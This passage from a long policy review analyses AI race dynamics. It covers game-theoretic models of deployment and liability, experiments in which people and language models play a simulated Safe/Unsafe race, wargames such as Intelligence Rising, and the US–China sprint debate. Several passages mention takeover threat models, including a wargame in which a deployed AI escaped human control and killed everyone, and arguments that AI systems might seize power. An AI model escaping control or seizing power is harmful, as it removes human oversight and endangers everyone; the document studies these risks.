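| 3.75 to 6.25 | 26.25 to 51.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 6.25 | Above 51.25 | Both do better by racing than if nobody deployed |

The suicide region is exactly the range where the states face a trust dilemma. At V = 3 and D = 10, a state that expects its rival to deploy will also deploy, since a payoff of −0.6 is better than −2. If it expects the rival to wait, it will wait too, since 0 is better than −0.6. A worse catastrophe widens this range, which Tan describes as a trap but in which mutual restraint is also stable.

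The models therefore differ on what happens when one side waits. Tan compares a state deploying now with its rival deploying now, at the same risk. In the other models, a state's restraint can mean that nobody deploys, or that deployment comes later and is safer. Tan's own formula for safety implies that delay would greatly reduce the risk. If π is 0.8 now, doubling the time for safety research would raise it to 0.96, and at D = 10 the follower's expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.4.

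Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side can assume the other will accelerate.

Another argument for his position does not need this assumption. Suppose two states agree to wait until AGI is 96% safe. A state that keeps its word until the agreement ends has an even chance of deploying first. If it deployed one day early, it would certainly be first, at almost the same risk. If each state expects the other to reason this way, each will want to deploy a day earlier still, and so on back to the present. The states can avoid this if their agreement has no fixed end, or if they decide in advance how to share the benefits.

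Monitoring helps too, if it gives each side time to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. When the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels they may either race or keep to a safe pace, and when it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. The shared danger restrains the companies because the leader can reduce it by pausing. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, since one that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

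Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much three companies would slow down if they decided jointly. Each company in his model considers the danger to itself but ignores the danger to the others. Racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that companies would race at that speed. His figures illustrate what coordination might achieve, but they are not evidence that companies would accept a 75% risk.

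Delay is valuable in Gan's model only because safety research continues in the meantime. If the companies learned nothing in that time, a slower takeoff would only expose them to dangerous systems for longer.

### Which assumption is more realistic?

Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 even as experts warned of catastrophe. This fits his model, but it fits the other models equally well if leaders did not believe the warnings, because a small C or c also leads to a race.

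Evidence about what one side does when the other slows down would be more useful. Tan's assumption is most plausible if the rival is only weeks or months behind, would take similar risks, and can work in secret. It is also more plausible with many competitors, since one of them may deploy regardless of what the rest do. The opposite assumption is more plausible if the rival relies heavily on copying or stealing the leader's models, because a pause by the leader would then slow both.

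The atomic bomb provides an example of each. In 1944 General Groves acted as if the only alternative to an American bomb was a German one, but Germany had no serious bomb programme and would not have gone first if the Americans had stopped. After Hiroshima, there is little reason to think that an American pause would have ended the Soviet project, which Stalin had given top priority.

Tan accepts that monitoring can change the game, because a leader that knows its rival is a long way from AGI can stop worrying about being overtaken and judge deployment by its risks. But he also expects that a laggard may deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it sees that the leader is close to success. His model is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a close race. The other models describe the years before that, when one side can pause and both still have time to check on each other, so rivals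 who want an agreement would do better to make it then.

### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan thinks voluntary pauses would fail, so he proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to impose a private penalty on the leader for an unsafe AGI, in addition to the harm that everyone suffers. The penalty doesn't cancel out, because the follower doesn't bear it. If the penalty is 2D, the leader takes account of the full harm to both states, and at D = 10 it waits until V reaches 6.25.

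No company or state could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan admits, and nobody could collect the money after human extinction. He therefore wants developers to deposit money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In his equation, however, developers pay the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, a much smaller sum would have the same effect (4 instead of 20 in the example). The scheme would then depend heavily on how good the certificates were.

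A regulator could impose such a rule on companies in its own country. It is harder to see who would impose it on the United States and China, the two players Tan has in mind.

His other proposal is to raise the follower's share of the prize. The suicide region disappears when

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example, this is 40% at D = 10 and almost 49% at D = 100. Sharing has an advantage over liability. At the new threshold of 6.25, a leader that shares the prize breaks even. One that faces the penalty still expects to lose 2, and it deploys because following would be just as bad.

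Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. But the winner would have to keep this promise after winning, and if AGI gives its owner power over everyone else, nobody could force the winner to pay. A rival that knows this has little reason to slow down. The promise is more believable when the winner's power is limited, but then the race is already less dangerous. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that the winner would dominate, and the loser could expect to keep 30% of the value without any treaty, Tan's threshold for deployment would rise from 1.25 to about 3.1.

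Gan examines a form of sharing that does not depend on the winner's goodwill. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in his model all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late and selectively, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, so openness among American companies alone could make the race with China closer.

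### Would a small disaster slow the race?

Some people expect governments to cooperate after a "warning shot", an AI accident that is serious but leaves most people unharmed. Tan argues that an accident would lead states to expect a larger D, which doesn't affect when they deploy. In his view, only an accident severe enough to bring in liability or prize-sharing would slow the race.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which presents the argument to policymakers, gives a somewhat different reason, that states see certain defeat as worse than a probable catastrophe. Tan's equations do not require that preference, since a follower with S = 0 gets 0 if the AGI is safe and −D if it is not. A state could consider catastrophe far worse than defeat and still race, as long as it believed the danger was the same whoever went first.

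The claim about warning shots is too strong even within Tan's model. An accident would probably teach people more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad one could be, and π does affect the decision. If an accident cut π from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for deployment would double to 2.5, because the prize would be less likely to materialise. Some states that were about to deploy would then wait.

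An accident could restrain the racers more in a trust dilemma, where each side needs to believe that the other is also afraid. Abraham and colleagues think that cooperation requires common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other does too. A public accident could create this common knowledge more effectively than a confidential warning. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal states and σ = 0.1, raising C from 1 to 3 turns an inevitable race into one that trust could prevent.

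The effect of an accident depends largely on who has it. An accident that seems to come from a flaw in all advanced AI lowers each side's confidence in its own system, but one that looks like the result of a rival's carelessness lowers only π_rival, and the saviour premium grows. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, but those incidents involved their own systems. An American accident might make Washington more cautious while persuading Beijing that it must not let the Americans finish first.

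## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In the models of the last two sections, racers work out which choice serves them best and make it. Real people may not do this, and experimenters can check by paying them to take part in a simple simulated race. So far, researchers have run one such experiment about AI, many experiments on risk-taking in other contests, tests of language models, and role-playing games in which people act as governments and AI companies.

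### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. The race worked as follows:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each round also paid a small amount. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
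3. After each round, both players saw what the other had chosen, how far each had got and how much risk each had built up.
4. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so an average race took nine.
5. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. Players who finished level split the prize.
6. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Players who tied ran the same risk, and losers ran none.

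These rules make the following expected earnings, in units, for two players who behave alike throughout an average race:

| Both players choose | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, but at the higher levels they do much worse. Restraint is still hard to sustain at 90%, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race, that move raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. A rival who answers with an Unsafe move draws level and erases the gain.

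### What predicted an unsafe choice

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

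The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is significant in a direct comparison, but not in the regressions, which adjust for nationality and other characteristics. The groups differed in nationality, with 69% of the people in the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

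The regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han ran most of these analyses after their predictions had failed, so the results are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

The best-supported result is that players tended to respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest regression, the coefficient on the opponent's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who had just chosen Safe. Such a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The effect is weaker in the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. The coefficient there is 0.282, just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). This may be partly because two people who keep responding to each other's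 moves end up playing alike, and the baseline accounts for some of that similarity.

Players who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later on, although this result is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

### Does falling behind drive unsafe play?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression omits the player's first-round choice.

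In the same regression, the pattern is reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe. They were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position for all players, also show slightly more unsafe play among those ahead, though this could be chance. Position is hard to separate from habit because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so those ahead are often the ones who have taken the most risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

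The rules also give a trailing player an unusual reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up can collect the higher payment each round without risk. A trailing developer in a real AI race has no such protection, because a carelessly built system could harm its makers even if they were behind.

Some careful players probably did take more risks when they fell behind, but the experiment better supports the claim that people match a rival's recklessness.

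### Risk-taking in other contests

Earlier experiments on tournaments offer somewhat better evidence about people who are behind. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low, when a gamble would improve their standing, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The results vary with the rules, gender, and whether someone has won or lost before.

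How far behind a competitor is also affects how much risk they take. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Genakos and Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who must announce how much they will try to lift. Heavier lifts bring a better place if they succeed but are more likely to fail. The athletes just behind the leaders took greater risks than the leaders or those far down the ranking. This matches the pattern in Stafford and colleagues' model.

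Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010) adds that the leader's best choice depends on whether competitors' gambles succeed and fail together. Suppose two laboratories can bet on the same untested method. If it works for one, it will work for the other, so the leader can protect its position by making the same bet as the laggard. If the bets are independent, the leader does better by playing safe. In an experiment, people mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

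An athlete who fails a lift can lose a medal but endangers no one else. These findings, like Anderson and Cabral's model of contests, therefore apply more directly to bold research bets than to skipped safety tests.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Most of the models are small, cheap versions, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "frontier" for them. The most capable was probably Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

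The models behaved very differently on the same task. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, and people averaged 56%.

The models also reacted differently to the risk of a setback. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices for people, excluding the first round, and for five of the models.

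| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme policy, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. In both cases, its two copies reached the better of the two outcomes in the earlier table of earnings.

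Game theory does not predict what people did either. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham and colleagues report that, at its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. People barely changed their behaviour between 60% and 90% risk. The model comes closer to the human results only if its players often switch strategy at random and respond weakly to what each strategy earns.

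The title of Pham and colleagues' paper refers to a comparison of how people and models began their races. A computer program sorted 760 records of the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, and all eleven appeared among the 340 people. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two of the patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. But records from hundreds of different people will vary more than 60 records from one model. It would be fairer to compare each model with one person who ran the race many times.

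The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the level of risk. A model can therefore choose Unsafe about as often as people do, but for quite different reasons.

Pham and colleagues varied the models' instructions by describing a company executive as anything from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tested this way. The 98-point rise was in GPT-5.4-nano, even though that model hardly reacted to the risk of losing everything. If a company let such a model make its decisions, a sentence in the instructions could affect those decisions more than the actual danger does.

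#### Races with more players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose. The payments in each round also changed with the number of players, so these races don't test the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams usually increase the danger.

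Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that habit, rather than position, explains the reversal. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference.

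#### Do the models understand the race?

A language model can make a valid move without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17%.

Its choices also depended on details that should not matter. In one test, the experimenters labelled the two moves P and Q and told different stories around the same race. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Larger models may well understand the race better, but Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for this model. Their results mainly show how particular models respond to particular instructions and are a poor guide to what human leaders would do.

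### Role-playing an AI race

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies over several years of rapid progress in AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

The game usually has four teams: the United States, China and a company from each country. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two political actions and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. After all the teams have committed to their choices, a facilitator works out the results with dice and personal judgment. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI, and a team that deploys it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

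The facilitators saw some things happen again and again:

- Companies almost always raced each other when research was public, and tended to neglect safety until close to the end.
- Teams stole each other's research by hacking, often late in the game, so that a leader could lose its advantage in a single turn.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. In a few games, a team used nuclear weapons.
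- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the technology together. When one did, at least one party usually broke it.
- No team delayed deployment because of safety fears, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

Some teams agreed to pause before anyone had reached AGI, and those games tended to end better. The best results came when players saw the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to check compliance. This fits the argument that rivals who want an agreement should seek it before the last stage of a close race, but the evidence comes from a small number of games.

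TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within the first hour, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and nobody had spent anything on safety research that turn. One team then deployed a system without knowing whether it was safe, and it escaped human control and killed everyone.

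### Why the games are weak evidence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly report that they gathered their results from memory. Three facilitators, who had also designed the game and later co-wrote the paper, listed what they remembered, then grouped their answers in a discussion led by a fourth author. The facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For most patterns, the paper gives a phrase such as "quite a few games" instead of a count, so readers cannot tell whether the side that was behind attacked in five games or in twenty. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons between games, so their memories were not independent.

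Some of the findings follow from the rules. For example, companies outpace governments in most games, but the designers built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would experience rapid change. They were surprised when real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. TIME points out that the game assumes powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If that is wrong, we can learn little from how the games end.

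The players were unusual too. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Most games were held online, in Britain or in the United States. The facilitators found that players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, but this is mostly evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese leaders.

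The refusal to delay deployment is the most worrying result, since so many players knew about the risks. But players with a few minutes left and a chance to win may just want to see how the story ends, and they face no real consequences if the dice go badly. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator in Paris, told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong, which a game can do well even if it isn't a good forecast.

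The US government has also held exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to work through how the United States and China might act as AGI approached. The participants included officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce. They knew far more than outsiders about how their government makes decisions, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

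RAND runs a larger public series. Girven, writing for its team, reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, in which players form a mock committee of the National Security Council and advise on a robot insurgency. The players respond to a crisis that has already begun, so their choices give little evidence of whether they would have raced towards it.

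### What carries over to states and companies

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment competed for a £2 prize and could lose only their own earnings from the race. They could not harm anyone else, so the experiment does not test whether the risk of a disaster that strikes all the players would restrain them. They also could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or offer to share the prize, all of which leaders of states and companies can do. These leaders have much more at stake, and they decide with colleagues who may hold them back or urge them on. There is little reason to expect any effect to be the same size for them.

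The tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to carry over to other settings. In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, many players also follow rules close to tit for tat, which means doing whatever the other player did last time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing depends on one side's restraint making the other side's restraint more likely. Copying would have that effect, but players in the race experiment showed only a moderate tendency to answer Safe with Safe and Unsafe with Unsafe.

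After every round, players in the experiment saw exactly what their rival had done. An AI company cannot easily see how long a competitor spent testing its latest system, and governments know even less about each other's secret projects. Leaders can misjudge a rival, as the Americans did with the German bomb and Soviet missiles, and become reckless because they wrongly believe the rival is. Rivals can copy a developer's restraint only if they can see it, so careful developers have a reason to let rivals verify their precautions.

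Intelligence Rising includes much of what the experiment leaves out, such as theft, bargaining and attacks. That makes it useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked, but it can't show how likely they are. Researchers could learn more by changing one rule at a time, for example by giving half the groups a reliable way to verify an agreement. People who had no part in designing the game could record what each group did.

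## A sprint to superintelligence or a long contest between the United States and China

Researchers who model a race between two states usually have the United States and China in mind. Some American officials and writers want their country to sprint for superintelligence, while others expect a contest lasting decades. The two countries have different strengths, so the length of the contest may affect which comes out ahead.

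### The case for an American sprint

Aschenbrenner gave the most influential version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. A dictatorship could use it to conquer other countries and to control its own people completely. He thought China, which many Americans did not take seriously as a competitor, could catch up once the Communist Party understood how important AGI was, unless American laboratories became much harder to steal from.

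The argument is strongest when it includes safety. Aschenbrenner thought a close race would be the most dangerous, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a leader that can see its rivals takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that if the two countries were level at every stage, it would make sense for both to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. On this view, a large American lead protects everyone, because only a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

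Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a sprint, set out two more arguments for it. The first is that slowing down may do little for safety, because researchers need advanced models to study and may need their help with the research. The second is that delay postpones whatever AGI could do to cure diseases and make people richer.

They identify four assumptions behind the case for a sprint: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts all four will see little point in waiting, because they would believe that superintelligence is coming anyway and the only open question is who builds it.

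American officials speak of a race, but they have not adopted all of this reasoning. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission did not explain in its recommendation how fast it expected AI to improve after AGI, or how long a lead the country would need. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought that most of Washington still wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

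In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", the Trump administration argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. That would be a reason to sell a lot of AI even if progress were slow. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) points out that the administration also resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, to the dismay of many national security experts. A government that expected an intelligence explosion within a few years would probably not have allowed those sales.

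Rendall and colleagues quote two of President Trump's statements reported in September 2026. He said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was leading China and would stay ahead. He didn't say what winning would look like or how far ahead the country was. Aschenbrenner's case depends on a fast takeoff, in which a lead of months could be enough. Trump's statements imply that the race has a winner, but they don't commit the government to any view of the takeoff.

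### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the advocates' assumptions and argue that they make a sprint self-defeating. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in a rapid leap and undermines nuclear deterrence, as it must to be decisive. If governments understand this and care most about their own survival, a sprint runs into three dangers:

1. **War.** The rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. It would hold back only if it did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. The advocates' own assumptions rule out ignorance of the stakes, and the project would be too big to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, so the sprint could fail.
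2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power could also defeat those of the country that built it. The rapid leap that would make it decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. **Power at home.** The people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country too. A hurried, secret project would give the public no say in it.

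This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. But *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely loss of control is, so in the sprint-or-patience calculation it shows that the harm C is large but not that the probability r is high. An advocate of sprinting can also reply that a Chinese project would be just as dangerous, as in Tan's model.

Aschenbrenner's position avoids part of the trap because he did not think China was fully aware of the stakes in 2024, so the United States might build a lead before China recognized them. But a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would probably alert China. And as long as China is not racing, the United States has less reason to hurry.

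Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections. They thought compliance would be fairly easy to check, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. That now seems optimistic, because the leading companies train general-purpose models, sell them to other businesses and use them in their own research. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be even harder to monitor.

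Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would raise the risk of several catastrophes. AI systems might seize power, or their owners might use them to dominate everyone else. A rival might start a preventive war. Smaller shocks could accumulate until society could no longer cope, or people could gradually lose control by handing over more and more decisions, without any single disaster. These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the others. Some could also arise long after the first AGI, when the winner of the race might think the danger had passed.

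Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States might lose a race it had provoked. They also think a country can make the world safer without waiting for a treaty. No government wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so the United States could publish what it learns about keeping AI under control, much as it shared information about nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. But while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, some safety methods, such as OpenAI's training with human feedback, make AI more useful. Sharing them would help a rival catch up.

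### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for a sprint depends on China already racing or being likely to start. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public about beating America to superintelligence. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) found little public evidence that the Chinese state took the prospect of an AGI breakthrough seriously enough to prepare extreme measures. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly unused.

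China's published strategy is mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of the potential market by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies are also following quite different commercial plans, so their work does not look like a single state project. According to a spring 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud service, while MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad.

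The exceptions include DeepSeek, which Webster counts among the sprinters, and Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence. Chinese technologists may also have political reasons to keep quiet about such ambitions, because the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible threat to its power. Webster cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz, who warns that Beijing could be secretly committed to AGI.

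China may also be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the chips for anything else. If so, its restraint could end when it gets more chips. There is fairly good evidence that China had not begun an open national sprint by the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it could compete on equal terms.

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and three colleagues traced how American technology companies used it. One of the four summarises their study in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*:

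- In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI. Both won large contracts.
- Under President Biden, officials came to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They restricted China's access to advanced chips.
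- The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. Aschenbrenner himself later started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

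These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Some of the people who made them had warned about AI for years and wanted restrictions that would reduce American chipmakers' sales. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. The study's most useful evidence may be that Biden's officials used the story to justify limits on chip exports, while the Trump administration used the same story to justify deregulation.

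### Which country could last longer?

In a long contest, staying power matters more than a lead of a few months. The table compares the two countries using the Cipher Brief article, which gives sources for only some of its figures; Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 blog post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*; and UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney. The electricity figures come from each country's energy agency, the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics, and the survey from the polling company Ipsos.

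| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI | About 10 times China's | Partly dependent on Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910C |
| New generating capacity in 2024 | About 50 gigawatts | More than 400 gigawatts |
| Capital | Over $500 billion a year committed by technology firms for 2025–2027 | No comparable building boom |
| Research | Leads in the most-cited papers | Leads in total papers, with over 70% of AI patent filings |
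| Share of new industrial robots in 2024 | About 6% | 54% |
| People who thought AI products did more good than harm (2024) | 39% | 83% |

America's clearest advantage is in chips, but it depends on factories in Taiwan. UTS calls Huawei's Ascend 910C chip comparable to the best American products. That is generous for a single chip, since Huawei gets its most impressive results by linking 384 of them. Such systems use a lot of electricity, which is China's greatest strength. Much of China's new generating capacity is solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but its lead over the United States is still very large. Webster warns that energy could become a critical bottleneck for American AI.

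American spending on AI comes almost entirely from private companies. Webster puts private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, compared with $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. The Cipher Brief calls the private spending "chaotic and unsustainable". Investors could withdraw if profits disappoint, and the government would then have to decide whether to replace a sum many times its own AI budget.

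According to the Cipher Brief, China also produces about half of the world's AI researchers, but many of them have gone to work in the United States. How long they stay depends partly on visas and on how welcome they feel. Webster thinks that in a long contest against a country with four times its population, the United States would need to recruit researchers from everywhere and work closely with India.

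Evidence on adoption is harder to interpret. By spring 2026 more than 100 million people a day were using ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded over 700 million times. These figures measure popularity, which does not necessarily make an economy more productive. The robot figures are more informative, because a country with many automated factories has more places to use better AI. Armed forces also have to adopt the technology, and the American military can take more than a year to certify a new model and its supplier.

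Public support could matter a lot if AI starts to eliminate jobs. The Cipher Brief cites World Bank data that put 60% of American workers at risk of displacement, without an adequate safety net. The Ipsos survey suggests that the Chinese government would meet less resistance. But the survey was online, so it probably overrepresents educated people in Chinese cities, and the Chinese public has fewer ways to express opposition.

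The United States leads mainly in what it takes to train the best models, while China is ahead in much of what it takes to spread AI through an economy.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Published estimates of the American lead range from a few months to two years, mainly because they measure different things.

According to the Cipher Brief, the gap between the two countries' frontier models had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months by spring 2026. The article does not explain how the gap was measured, and the figure excludes anything released since. It estimates how long Chinese companies take to match an American model's capabilities. Some of them may do this by distillation, so the figure doesn't show how far behind they would be without it. It also excludes models that American companies keep for internal use.

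Astral Codex Ten treats America's tenfold advantage in computing power as equivalent to a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to a full generation of models. This conversion implies that developers multiply the computing power behind their best models by three to ten each year. If that growth slows, China would need longer to reach America's present level, though America's progress would slow too.

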